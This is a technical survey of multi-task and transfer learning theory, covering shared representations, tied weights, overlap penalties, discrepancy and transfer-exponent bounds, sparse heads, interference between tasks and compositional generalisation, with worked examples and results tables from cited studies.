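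The learner also doesn't need to know which task each input comes from. The pooled predictor s·x equals u_t·x on every input from task t. It has length B√T and nT examples to learn from, so the standard bound again gives B√T/√(nT) = B/√n. Pooled least squares is equivalent to T separate regressions, because any weight vector splits into one part per subspace, the errors on task t depend only on part t, and a penalty on the squared length is the sum of the penalties on the parts. The one danger is a length limit that doesn't grow with T. When T = 100, a pooled predictor fitted under squared error with length at most B returns only a tenth of the correct value.

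No joint method can improve on B/√n by using the other tasks' data. If the subspaces are fixed and each u_t is drawn independently at random, the other tasks' data contain no information about u_t. A learner with data from task t alone could therefore simulate the other tasks' data, run the joint method and get the same expected error.

The bound still holds, but its term for learning the shared representation no longer shrinks as T grows. That would require a class of representations with fixed capacity, and here d is at least rT, so the capacity grows with the number of tasks. Counting unknowns in linear regression gives the same result. With k = 1 and d = rT, kd/(nT) + k/n equals r/n + 1/n, compared with r/n for a task learned alone.

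The result is worse for a new task. If the environment contains M such regions, each with its own target, the head weight has to be B√M and the representation term is √(2π)·B·√(M/T). This term is small only when there are many more training tasks than regions, so that a new task almost always falls in a region the training data covered. The shortest weight vector that fits the data has no component in a region without training data, so the feature is zero for every input there.

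### Separate inputs and a useful common step

Baxter's preprocessing step, which removes small rotations from an image, can help with every task even if each task uses characters from a different script and no image belongs to two tasks. If we choose the step from a million candidate procedures, the capacity of that choice is ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, however many scripts there are. With T tasks, its contribution to the per-task bound therefore scales as 13.8/T.

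The difference comes from the class H. In the form example, h can be any linear function of the 10,000 entries, so fixing its weights on one firm's block leaves the weights on every other block free. But in the preprocessing example, a procedure chosen on Latin letters also determines how Japanese characters are processed.

We can turn the first case into the second without touching the inputs. Suppose entry j of every block answers the same question, and we allow only representations that apply the same weights to each block. This is equivalent to moving every block to a common position and then learning features of 100 entries. If the firms' target vectors, once moved, lie in a common k-dimensional subspace, the heads need only length B, and the main terms are c₁·B·k/√(nT) and c₂·B·√(k/(rn)). For the same numbers and k = 1:

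| Method | Representation term | Head term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | – | – | 0.50 |
| Joint, free weights in every block | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Joint, same weights in every block | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the restriction is wrong, for example because each firm lists its questions in a different order, tied weights may fit none of the firms well, even when the excess risk is small.

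*Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* defines a coverage coefficient μ that depends on the representation class. For each candidate representation h′ in the class, the residual is the part of the true features that no linear function of h′ can reproduce. The coefficient μ is the smallest number such that, for every h′, the residual's covariance on the new task is at most μ times its covariance on each training task. The diversity factor 1/ν in the error bound is at most μ times a similar coefficient for the heads.

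For the free linear class, some h′ is correct on all the training blocks and zero on a new firm's block. The part it misses is then zero in the training tasks but nonzero in the new task, so no finite μ works. This is the c = 0 case of Du and colleagues' variance condition. For the tied class, the moved inputs have the same distribution in every task, so μ = 1 even though the original inputs are perpendicular. According to the paper, training error is generally uninformative about a new task with disjoint inputs, but the tied class is an exception.

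*Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) describes a related 2008 study by Ben-David and Borbely. They assumed that the transformations linking the tasks form a group, meaning that we can combine and undo them. They also assumed that transforming any predictor in the class gives another predictor in the class.

### Do ordinary networks carry a rule across regions?

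A neural network uses the same weights for all inputs, but a large one is flexible enough to treat each region differently. The theory therefore leaves open whether it behaves more like the tied function class or the free one. Experiments on invariance, where certain changes to the input should not alter the answer, mostly suggest that it behaves more like the free one. These experiments use label classes within one task instead of separate tasks, but the question is the same.

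Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, rotated every handwritten digit to N evenly spaced angles. They trained networks on every pose of nine digits and every pose except upright of the tenth. A network that had learned rotation as a general rule would recognise the missing pose. With N = 8, a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did much worse on the missing pose than on ordinary test images, and more than 1,000 passes through the data didn't help. Accuracy on the missing pose improved as N increased.

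Their theory explains why the number of angles matters. Very wide networks behave like kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar training points. Take one image each of two digits, all N rotations of both, and labels of +1 and −1. If we leave out one image, the prediction error there is approximately

(1/λ_N) / (average of 1/λ over all frequencies)

The λ's are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the images, one for each frequency around the circle of rotations. λ_N belongs to the highest-frequency pattern, which switches sign at every step between the two digits. The error is small if the network's similarity between the two digits is low or if the rotations are closely spaced. In both cases the missing pose gets its label from neighbouring poses of the same digit, so the network need not have learned anything about rotation from the others. The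 theory also explains the success of architectures with the right symmetry built in, which correspond to the tied class.

In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found a similar failure with unbalanced data. They used 49 classes of Japanese characters, with 4,828 training images in the largest class and five in the smallest, and randomly changed the rotation, the background brightness or the thickness of the strokes. They then measured how much the same kind of change to a test image shifted a network's predicted probabilities. The predictions were much less stable for small classes, even when the network saw those classes more often in training. The pattern persisted when every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes differed only in having more altered copies of them. Stability therefore depended mainly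 on the variety of changes a network had seen within each class.

Their remedy resembles tying the weights. They trained a generative model to alter images without giving it class labels, then used it to produce varied examples of the small classes. The resulting classifiers were more stable on small classes and more accurate on several unbalanced benchmarks. The method worked for brightness and stroke thickness, but they did not try it on rotation because they knew of no such model that had learned to rotate images.

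A network with the right invariance can do much better on a new task. In experiments on synthetic images, *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that a match between the invariances learned in training and those the new task needs mattered far more than the number of training samples, the architecture or the classes of the training images.

### Sharing only where the inputs overlap

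Most real tasks have inputs that partly overlap. In *Multi-Task Learning with Covariate-Overlap Regularization*, Sui, Xu and colleagues adjust how strongly tasks share each direction of the representation according to this overlap. The prediction for task t is g(x) + β_t·h(x), where g and h are neural networks common to all tasks and β_t is a vector of k task-specific weights that average to zero over the tasks.

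To measure the cost of sharing between tasks t and s, they replace β_t and β_s by one common vector a and add up the mean squared changes in the two tasks' predictions, each on its own inputs. With the best choice of a, the cost is

½·(β_t − β_s)ᵀ Ω_ts (β_t − β_s), where Ω_ts = 2Σ_t(Σ_t + Σ_s)⁺Σ_s

Here Σ_t is the average of h(x)h(x)ᵀ over task t's inputs, and ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The training objective is the squared error plus the penalty, averaged over all pairs of tasks and multiplied by a strength λ. If Σ_t and Σ_s are equal, Ω_ts equals them too. If there is a single feature, with mean square 1 in one task and 0.01 in the other, Ω_ts is about 0.02, while the simple average is 0.505. The second task has almost no data on that feature, so the penalty barely pulls the two tasks' weights together.

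Ω_ts is zero if the tasks have no feature direction in common. If the features are the form's raw entries, the firms don't overlap, so the penalty disappears and each β_t depends only on its own data. Moving the blocks to a common position makes every Σ_t the same, and the penalty then applies in full. The penalty therefore depends on how much the features overlap, and they can overlap completely even when the inputs are disjoint.

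For fixed g and h, with noise of variance σ², the average error over tasks is an exact sum over directions, divided by T. Each direction contributes

(c/(1 + c))²·θ² + (σ²/n)/(1 + c)²

where θ is the true difference between the tasks in that direction and c is proportional to λ and to the overlap there. The first part is bias from pulling different tasks together, and the second is noise. With σ²/n = 0.01 and c = 1, sharing cuts the noise from 0.01 to 0.0025 and pays off if θ² is below 0.03. Where the overlap is zero, c = 0 and nothing changes.

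A second theorem covers learning g and h from the same data. With high probability, the excess risk is at most the sum of four terms:

- the lowest value in the class of excess risk plus penalty
- a capacity term for the whole set of predictors
- a term of order 1/√(nT) for an unlucky draw
- the cost of estimating the overlaps, proportional to λ·(V/v)²·ρ

V and v are upper and lower limits on the mean square of the features in any direction, for every task and every representation in the class, and ρ is the error in estimating the Σ's. ρ shrinks only like 1/√n, because each task's Σ has to be estimated separately. The theorem requires v to be positive and ρ to be at most v/2, so it excludes disjoint features. It doesn't cover the paper's own simulations either, where v is at most about 0.001 and the formula for ρ gives roughly 300 if the class contains the true representation. The exact formula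 for fixed features is better evidence for the method.

The simulations use 48 tasks in six groups of eight, with 100 training examples per task. When inputs differ, each group's inputs vary mainly in four of 24 directions, with a variance of 1 in those four and 0.001 in the rest. The table gives the mean excess squared error over 100 repetitions. The fourth method shrinks the task weights towards each other without taking the inputs into account.

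| Inputs and targets | One pooled network | Separate networks | Shared features, no penalty | Shrinkage that ignores inputs | Overlap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs, same targets | 0.102 | 0.391 | 0.228 | 0.104 | 0.102 |
| Different inputs, same targets | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| Same inputs, different targets | 1.134 | 0.637 | 0.771 | 0.688 | 0.657 |
| Both differ, moderately | 0.107 | 0.154 | 0.117 | 0.101 | 0.089 |
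| Both differ, strongly | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.106 |

The pooled network does badly when tasks have the same inputs but different targets, and much better when both differ. In the last two rows, each group's targets depend mainly on the four directions in which its inputs vary, so one function can sum the six groups' target vectors and nearly fit all six groups. Most of its remaining error comes from the smaller variation between tasks in the same group.

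The overlap penalty performs best in these two rows, where the design suits it. When Sui and colleagues instead drew the task weights without regard to the input groups, their method and the shrinkage that ignores inputs both had an error of 0.151. The two methods also differed little on real data, where the tasks were 11 tissues of the central nervous system and the networks predicted the activity of two genes from related genes. The average standardised error was 0.4805 with the overlap penalty and 0.4819 with the shrinkage that ignores inputs, and results varied by about 0.02 between repetitions. Both methods clearly beat separate networks, which had an error of 0.553.

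### Discrepancy, and why more data don't remove it

Overlap matters even more for a task that has inputs but no labels. Pentina and Lampert (2016), in *Multi-Task Learning with Labeled and Unlabeled Tasks*, study yes/no tasks of which only some have labels. For each task, their method trains a predictor on a weighted mixture of the labelled tasks' data. The bound rests on an inequality for any predictor f, a task t and a labelled task i:

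risk_t(f) ≤ risk_i(f) + disc(t, i) + λ_ti

The discrepancy disc(t, i) is the largest difference, over all pairs of predictors in the class, between how often the two predictors disagree on the inputs of t and how often they disagree on the inputs of i. The number λ_ti, unrelated to the penalty strength above, is the lowest total risk that a single predictor can achieve on the two tasks.

Let f* be the predictor that achieves λ_ti. On task t, f can be wrong only where f* is wrong or where f and f* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on task t exceeds their rate on task i by at most disc(t, i), and their rate on task i is at most the sum of their risks on that task. Combining these bounds gives the inequality.

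The full bound averages this over tasks and adds terms for the error of estimating its quantities from samples. These terms go to zero as the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples grow, but disc(t, i) does not, because it depends only on the two input distributions and the class. More unlabelled inputs only make the estimate of disc(t, i) more accurate. Pentina and Lampert estimate it by training a classifier to tell the two tasks' inputs apart, which more data makes easier if the inputs differ.

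The perpendicular subspaces are an extreme case. Suppose the labels are yes/no, given by the sign of u_t·x, and the class contains all linear classifiers through the origin. Two of these classifiers can agree on all of V_i and disagree on all of V_t, so the discrepancy is 1 and the bound is vacuous for any amount of data. Yet λ_ti is 0, because the sign of (u_t + u_i)·x is right on both tasks. Labels from task i aren't enough to identify this common predictor. With tied weights, any two classifiers disagree equally often on both tasks, so the discrepancy is 0. If the moved target vectors are also equal, labels from one task are enough for both. Transfer exponents, which relate excess risk on one dataset to excess risk on another, also fail in the untied case, since zero excess risk on V_i allows any excess risk on V_t.

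Even when a task has its own labels, borrowing data from other tasks is worthwhile only if it reduces the sampling error by more than the discrepancy it adds. Suppose the task's own data give a sampling error of 0.3, and eight other tasks of the same size each have a discrepancy of 0.4 from it. Weighting all nine equally cuts the sampling error to 0.1 but adds 8/9 of 0.4, or about 0.36, for a total of about 0.46. With a hundred times as much data for every task, the total is 0.03 without borrowing and about 0.37 with it. Pentina and Lampert's method therefore chooses the weights by minimising the estimated discrepancy plus the sampling terms that depend on them. It can't include λ_ti, which depends on missing labels, so it has to assume that tasks with similar inputs also have similar best predictors.

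They tested the method on 1,000 synthetic tasks, whose inputs are two-dimensional clouds with centres scattered over a 10 × 10 square, and on 957 tasks that each involve classifying one product's reviews as positive or negative. In both tests the method beat a multi-task baseline that uses one predictor for all the unlabelled tasks. Using the discrepancies to choose which tasks to label gave the same accuracy as a random choice with substantially fewer labelled tasks. With about half of the tasks labelled, the results were almost the same as with all of them labelled. This is possible in the synthetic test because the square holds about ten centres per unit of area and each cloud has a standard deviation of 1, so nearly every task has several close neighbours.

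## Tasks that each use a few features out of many

The firms with the common form had separate inputs. Tasks can also share the same inputs but need different features from them, as the detectors for "O" and "A" do. One large representation can serve all the tasks, but each task then uses only a small part of it.

### How many tasks use each feature?

Suppose there are M possible features, each takes p parameters to describe, and every task needs s of them. A task learned alone has to determine s·p parameters. Joint training determines each feature once, which costs M·p parameters in total, or M·p/T per task. The saving is the ratio of the two:

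s·p / (M·p/T) = T·s/M

This is also the average number of tasks that use each feature, because T tasks make T·s uses of M features. With M = 10,000 and s = 20, the saving is a factor of 2 at 1,000 tasks and 200 at 100,000. If T·s is smaller than M, joint training only has to learn the features in use, at most T·s of them, and there may be no saving.

The saving grows with T only if M stays fixed. If every additional thousand tasks use 10,000 new features, the saving stays at 2 no matter how many tasks we add.

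The count covers only the features. Each task also needs on the order of s·ln(M/s) = 124 examples to identify which 20 of the 10,000 features it uses and how to weight them. If p = 1,000, a task learned alone has 20,000 parameters to determine. With 100,000 tasks learned jointly, each needs about 100 examples for the features and 124 for the head, so the total per task falls by a factor of 89, compared with 200 if only the features are counted. However many tasks there are, the reduction cannot exceed a factor of p/ln(M/s), or about 160.

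If u tasks use a feature, they have u·n examples to learn it from, so it adds about p/(u·n) to each task's error, or p/n in total whatever u is. The average error over tasks is therefore the same whether features are used evenly or unevenly, but a task whose features no other task uses gains nothing from sharing. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* gives an extreme example where every task but one depends on a single feature and the remaining task depends on all the others. Only that task's own data help with it, so no method can guarantee a low error on the worst task without as many examples as that task would need if learned alone.

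The count also fails for linear features. A weighted sum of 20 linear functions of the input is one linear function with d weights, so a task learned alone has only d unknowns, not 20·d. The saving is then T/M, so 1,000 tasks gain nothing from sharing 10,000 linear features, while 100,000 tasks gain a factor of 10.

### Sparse heads

The bounds in the earlier sections describe this situation badly because k has to equal M. In linear regression the head term k/n is then 10,000/n, and a task needs about 10,000 examples to learn its head even if it uses only 20 features.

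A sparse head, in which most weights are zero, avoids this problem. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2009), in *Minimax rates of estimation for high-dimensional linear regression over ℓ_q-balls*, showed that the best possible squared error for such a head is of order s·ln(M)/n, which is 184/n here. This agrees with the 124 above up to a constant. Searching every set of 20 features is infeasible, but they note that efficient methods such as the Lasso reach the same rate under slightly stronger assumptions on the inputs.

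For linear features that we also have to learn, Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2012), in *Sparse coding for multitask and transfer learning*, proved a bound on the average excess risk over the training tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

L·α·√(2·S₁·(M + 12)/(nT)) + L·α·√(8·S_∞·ln(2M)/n) + √(8·ln(4/δ)/(nT))

Here L limits how fast the loss can change, and α is the largest allowed sum of the absolute values of a head's weights, a limit that favours sparse heads. S₁ and S_∞ are the trace norm and operator norm of the input covariance, each computed separately for every task and then averaged.

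M appears only as a logarithm in the head term. In the same researchers' later bound for dense heads of length B, the matching factor is B·√M, or 100·B when M is 10,000. A head of length B with 20 non-zero weights has α of at most B·√20, which gives a factor of B·√(20·ln 20,000), or about 14·B. This corresponds to about 200 examples for the sparse head against 10,000 for the dense one, though the comparison is rough because the two papers measure the inputs slightly differently.

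The bound has consequences that we can check against the count:

- When T is below M, the first term is larger than the error of learning alone, so the bound promises no gain. This matches the saving of T/M for linear features.
- Merging two unrelated groups of tasks, with M features and T tasks each, barely hurts. The first term stays the same because M and T both double. In the second, ln(2M) becomes ln(4M), which raises the term by 3.4% at M = 10,000.
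- For a new task, the first term becomes L·α·M·√(2π·S₁/T), so the bound needs far more than M² tasks, or 100 million here. Maurer and colleagues suspect that √(M/T) is the right rate, which would reduce this to far more than 10,000.

Sparse heads beat separate regressions and a dense shared subspace on synthetic tasks in 20 dimensions, where each task combined two of ten hidden features and had ten examples. They still did so when the model had four times as many features as necessary, but their performance fell quickly when it had too few. The dense method was better once each task used more than about 60% of the features.

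### Latent basis tasks

*Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-Task Learning* (Kumar and Daumé, 2012) uses nearly the same model but interprets the hidden features as latent basis tasks, and each observed task as a combination of a few of them. Two tasks belong to the same group if they use the same latent tasks, are unrelated if they share none, and partially overlap otherwise.

This allows more kinds of sharing than methods that cluster tasks with similar weight vectors. For example, those methods would put tasks with weight vectors w and −w in different clusters, although a single latent task describes both.

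Training starts from separate regressions for all tasks and takes their main common directions as the first guess at the latent tasks. It then alternates between two steps:

1. Fix the latent tasks and fit each task's weights on them, with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights.
2. Fix the weights and refit the latent tasks to all the data, with a penalty on their squared length.

Each step is a convex problem, but the whole isn't, so the procedure only reaches a local minimum.

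In one of their synthetic tests, four latent tasks in 20 dimensions generated three groups of ten tasks. Each group used two latent tasks and shared one with each neighbouring group. The model has 80 numbers for the latent tasks and 60 non-zero weights to fit from 450 training examples, while a task learned alone has 20 unknowns and only 15 examples. The table gives the error of the method and three alternatives, as root mean squared error in the first four rows and as the percentage of wrong answers in the last two.

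| Data | Separate | One subspace | Disjoint groups | Latent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disjoint groups | 1.04 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Synthetic, overlapping groups | 1.36 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Computer ratings by 190 people | 2.70 | 2.06 | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Exam scores in 139 schools | 10.67 | 10.18 | 10.18 | 10.04 |
| MNIST digits | 14.8 | 14.4 | 14.0 | 13.4 |
| USPS digits | 9.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

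Most of the gain on real data comes from sharing a representation at all. Partial overlap adds a further 0.25 on the computer ratings and about half a percentage point on the digits, but the improvement on the school data isn't statistically significant. None of these inputs has more than 100 dimensions, so the tests provide little evidence about problems with 10,000 features.

### Sparse heads need unmixed features

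A dense head can make the same predictions from any invertible linear mixture of the features. For example, if the learned features are the sum and the difference of two true ones, a different pair of weights gives the same predictions. But mixing can make a sparse head less sparse, because a task that uses only the first true feature now needs both learned ones. If the learned features mix all 10,000 true features, a head with 20 non-zero weights may need 10,000.

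In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) study tasks that each use a few features out of many. They call a representation disentangled if its features match the true ones up to order and scale. In a simulation where 5% of the features mattered, the Lasso on disentangled features beat both the Lasso on mixed features and ridge regression, which produces dense heads, on either kind. The advantage appeared only with very few examples, and all the methods performed similarly as the sample grew.

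Their main theorem shows that sparse heads can also undo the mixing. Given infinitely many tasks that meet certain conditions, a representation that fits every task perfectly with heads at least as sparse as the true ones must be disentangled. The most important condition is that, for every feature, the tasks that don't use it between them use all the others. If every task that uses curves also uses diagonals, this condition fails and the two features may stay mixed. The condition is stricter than ordinary task diversity. The tasks' input distributions may differ, but all tasks must share the same set of possible inputs, so the theorem doesn't cover tasks with separate inputs.

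On images of simple three-dimensional shapes, the method recovered the true features even when they were strongly correlated. On miniImageNet, a standard test in which each task has a few labelled photographs, sparse heads were only as accurate as dense ones. About 30% of the weights could be zero without reducing accuracy, but sparser heads were less accurate. The network had about 16,000 features and at most 25 training examples per task, so by the parameter count a dense head should have failed completely. That count assumes that the features vary equally in all directions and that nothing limits the weights, which are both probably untrue of a trained network.

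### Enough data, but no fast algorithm

The parameter count also leaves out computing time. *Multitask Learning via Shared Features* studies how long it takes to learn tasks with yes/no labels and d-bit inputs when the tasks together depend on at most k of the bits.

There is no obstacle when each label depends on whether a weighted sum of the relevant bits is positive and the sum never comes too close to zero, because at least one relevant bit is then noticeably correlated with the label. The paper's algorithm extends boosting, which combines many weak rules into a strong one, by requiring only that the rules beat guessing on average over the tasks. It runs in polynomial time, and once there are about ln d tasks, the number of examples per task doesn't depend on d. Naming one bit out of d takes only about ln d nats, so p is small and the gain is at most logarithmic.

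Other tasks, such as sparse parity, are harder. In sparse parity, the label depends on whether the number of 1s among k hidden bits, out of d, is even or odd. About k·ln d examples determine which k bits matter, but the known polynomial-time algorithms need about d^(1−1/k). For a million bits and k = 5, that is about 70 examples versus 63,000.

*Multitask Learning via Shared Features* assumes that these algorithms are the best possible and derives a hardness result for a related class of tasks. A polynomial-time algorithm can learn any single task in the class from a number of examples polynomial in k·ln d. When the data is split over about ln d tasks or more, a total of about k·ln d examples is still enough for an exhaustive search, but every polynomial-time algorithm needs about d^(1−1/k), whatever form its predictors take. The result depends on an unproved assumption and a particular input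 distribution, so it doesn't rule out fast algorithms for the tasks that occur in practice.

### Interference

So far each task has had its own head. If the tasks instead share all their weights, those that use different features conflict directly. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (Banayeeanzade, Soltanolkotabi and Rostami, 2024) derives the exact expected error for a linear model of this kind. The inputs are M independent standard normal features, and task t depends on its own subset of them through a weight vector w_t. A single weight vector has to fit the data of all tasks. Because M is larger than the total number of examples N = nT, many vectors fit perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest of these.

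With equal sample sizes and noise variance σ², the average excess risk is

(n/(TM))·(1 + N/(2(M − N − 1)))·Σ_t Σ_t' ‖w_t − w_t'‖² + (1 − N/M)·(average of ‖w_t‖²) + N·σ²/(M − N − 1)

The first term is the interference, which is zero if all the tasks have the same weights. The second is the part of the signal that N examples don't determine, and the third is the effect of noise. To compare the terms' sizes, suppose T = 10, n = 50, there is no noise, and the weight vectors have length 1, so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

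| M | Each task alone | Joint, same weights | Joint, no feature in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 5.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.85 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.04 |

Joint training with no common features is worse than predicting zero in every row. The harm is greatest when M is just above N = 500, even though the labels contain no noise. Both the gain and the harm shrink as M grows, but only because 500 examples then provide almost no information.

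The firms also had unrelated weight vectors, but one pooled predictor worked for all of them because their inputs were separate. Here every feature varies in every task, so a weight that one task needs adds error to the predictions for the others.

Giving each task its own head removes this conflict. Banayeeanzade and colleagues split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and trained networks on top of a frozen pretrained one. With one classification layer for all tasks, joint training did much worse than separate networks. When each task had its own classification layer, joint training did better. When they fitted each layer separately to each task, the resulting weights differed most between tasks in the classification layer. *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi-Task Learning* (2026) has since analysed linear tasks whose weights combine a common vector with a task-specific one, when the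 learner sees only some of the input features.

### How much can one representation carry?

Separate heads don't help if the representation is too small for all the tasks. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, gives a limit that holds for any learning algorithm and any amount of data. Suppose every input has a label for every task, and the representation Z can carry at most C bits of information about the input. Then

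Σ_t I(Z; Y_t) ≤ C + TC

I(Z; Y_t) is the information that Z contains about the label of task t. TC is the total correlation, the sum of the labels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it measures how much the labels repeat one another. The proof uses the identity

Σ_t I(Z; Y_t) = I(Z; all labels) + TC − Δ

where Δ is the total correlation that remains among the labels once we know Z. It can't be negative, and Z can't contain more information about the labels than about the input, so the limit follows.

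If 1,000 yes/no labels are independent and each task needs half a bit, the representation Z has to carry at least 500 bits. If all 1,000 labels are copies of one coin flip, their total correlation (TC) is 999 bits and Z needs only one bit. As with the parameter count, a new task adds little to what Z must carry only if it reuses information already in Z.

Khan also compares one representation for all tasks with a separate one for each cluster, at the same total budget. Clustering is better if it lowers Δ by more than the total correlation that crosses cluster boundaries. This exact rule requires both designs to use the whole budget for information about the labels.

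The experiments use a frozen language model, BERT, with small trainable updates to its weight matrices. The rank of an update, which limits how many directions it can change, stands in for C. The first test has 12 tasks, each detecting a different emotion in the same texts. The score is the probability that a text with the emotion ranks above one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Total rank | One update for all tasks | One update per cluster |
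|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.744 | – |
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.734 | 0.804 |
| 32 | 0.682 | 0.813 |

Clusters based on the similarity of the tasks' gradients also beat random clusters of the same sizes, which is good evidence of interference. Conflicts during training seem a better explanation for it than a shortage of capacity, because raising the common update's rank from 4 to 32 lowered the score. More rank should have helped if the update had been too small. On eight language tasks with different formats, the gains were much smaller. At rank 8, clusters scored 0.723 and fully separate updates 0.720, against 0.712 for a common update.

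Measurements inside trained models also suggest partial sharing. *CASS* (2026) ranks a transformer's attention heads (internal components unrelated to task heads) by how much more they contribute to one task than to the average task. For many pairs of tasks, the top 20% of heads overlap little. This is partly because the ranking leaves out heads that matter equally to every task.

### Recombining learned parts

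When tasks consist of reusable parts, a learner may be able to solve combinations it has never seen. If each task has J steps and applies one of D rules at each step, there are D^J possible tasks but only D·J rules to learn. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that training on D tasks, up to logarithmic factors, can be enough to generalise to all D^J.

For D = 10 and J = 6, there are a million tasks and 60 rules. Each randomly drawn task has a one-in-ten chance of containing a given rule, so about 70 such tasks together contain all 60 rules with 95% probability. The paper finds that an adversarial choice of tasks hinders generalisation. For example, a million examples from tasks that all start with the same rule contain no information about the other nine rules for the first step.

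Seeing every rule may not be enough, because the learner also has to separate them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) splits the problem into identifying the parts and then composing them, and gives sufficient conditions for identifying them. A model that has learned a whole solution as one template can't reuse its parts in other tasks.

Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, show how little data one part may need. They study one linear regression instead of separate tasks. Each example contains a few of d features, and some features are far rarer than others. The learner takes the shortest weight vector that minimises the training error. If there is no noise, it works as follows:

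1. Many examples contain only common features, and these examples determine the weights of the common features exactly.
2. Most of the rare features that occur in training appear in an example with no other rare feature. Subtracting the known contribution of the common features leaves the weight of the rare one.
3. Because the model is linear, correct weights give correct predictions for any combination, including two rare features that never appeared together.

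With noise, the squared error from a rare feature that occurs u times is about σ²·ln(d)/u. The theorem then requires the frequency of the i-th most common feature to fall faster than 1/i², rather than faster than 1/i as in the noiseless case. If rare features occur too often, they appear together and step 2 fails.

One experiment tested the idea on networks that had to add the values of three images. Most images were handwritten digits, but ten were characters from other alphabets, with values from 0 to 9, and each of these appeared only once in training. The test examples paired two of these ten images. Three of the four networks processed each image separately and then combined the results, while the fourth mixed the images from the first layer on.

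| Network | Test loss, no weight penalty | Test loss, strong weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate images, then a plain sum | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Separate images, then a linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Separate images, then a two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Images mixed from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

All the networks had a training loss below 0.06, so the large differences come from how well they recombined what they had learned. The weight penalty stopped the networks from memorising the single examples, and the mixed network memorised them but could not reuse them. The first three networks have the structure of the problem built in, much like the tied weights in the firms example. The test reuses the exact training images, so it measures recombination and not recognition of new drawings.

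Larger vision models often fail on combinations of concepts that were missing from training. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), accuracy dropped by 27% to 95% on such combinations. Adding more examples of the combinations already in training wasn't enough to fix this, but training on a greater variety of combinations helped.

*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) notes that most studies test models on only a few, often random, splits of the combinations into training and test sets. It concludes that many successes of models that produce the answer directly may be artefacts of benchmark design. A combination that seems new can be equivalent to one in the training set, for example if it only swaps two steps whose order doesn't affect the result.

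## Datasets whose relevance to the target is unknown

Data from one task can be of little use for another even when both need the same features, combined in the same way. In the post-office example, the same classifier for the letter "A" is best at every office, but offices differ in their scanners, their customers' handwriting and how carefully their staff label images. Suppose we want a classifier for one office, the target, and have n labelled images from each of T other offices, the sources. We know which office each image came from, but not which offices are informative about the target.

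### What a source example is worth

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, which the *Annals of Statistics* published in 2022, measure relevance by the transfer exponent. A source has transfer exponent ρ if, for some constant C_ρ, every classifier f in the class satisfies

excess risk of f on the target ≤ C_ρ · (excess risk of f on the source)^(1/ρ)

If ρ = 1, a classifier that is nearly the best on the source is also nearly the best on the target. If ρ = 2, an excess risk of 0.0001 on the source guarantees only about 0.01 on the target, and ρ = ∞ guarantees nothing. A source's n examples count as about n^(1/ρ) target examples, so 10,000 source images count as about 10,000 target images if ρ = 1, 100 if ρ = 2 and 10 if ρ = 4.

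Sources with quite different inputs can still be useful. Suppose the images are points on a map, with a straight line separating the "A"s from the rest. One office's points lie around the northern end of the line and another's around the southern end. The two offices have no inputs in common, and the discrepancy between them, which enters the bounds of Pentina and Lampert, has its maximum value, 1. But if the class contains only straight lines, enough data from the north determine the line's position and slope, and the line then classifies the southern points correctly too. The exponent ρ is 1, with a constant that grows with the distance between the two regions. If the class also contained curves that can bend freely between the regions, northern data would give no information about the boundary in the south, and ρ would be infinite.

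The exponent rises above 1 when a source has few inputs near the boundary. Suppose inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, the answer is "yes" above 0, and the target's inputs are spread evenly. The source's inputs are as dense as the target's below 0, but above 0 their density starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance from 0. Moving a classifier's boundary from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts its error from 5% to 0.5% on the target and from 0.5% to 0.005% on the source. The target error falls tenfold while the source error falls a hundredfold, so ρ = 2. In the opposite direction the exponent is 1, because no classifier does worse on the source than on the target. Discrepancies are usually symmetric, so they miss this difference.

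### Noise and the rate

The other quantity that matters is β, a number between 0 and 1 that describes how noisy the labels are. Suppose the class contains two classifiers that differ on only one ambiguous shape. The shape makes up a fraction p of the images, and its label is right with probability (1 + b)/2. The wrong classifier has an excess risk of ε = p·b. Identifying the right one takes about 1/b² labelled examples of the shape, which means about 1/(p·b²) images in total.

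The Bernstein class condition limits how common such a shape can be. It requires that any classifier with excess risk ε disagree with the best one on at most a fraction C_β·ε^β of the inputs. In the worst case, ignoring constants, p = ε^β and b = ε^(1−β), so we need 1/ε^(2−β) images. So n images from the target give an excess risk of order n^(−1/(2−β)). With n = 1,000, this is 0.032 for β = 0 (the slow rate), 0.01 for β = 1/2 (an intermediate rate) and 0.001 for β = 1 (the fast rate).

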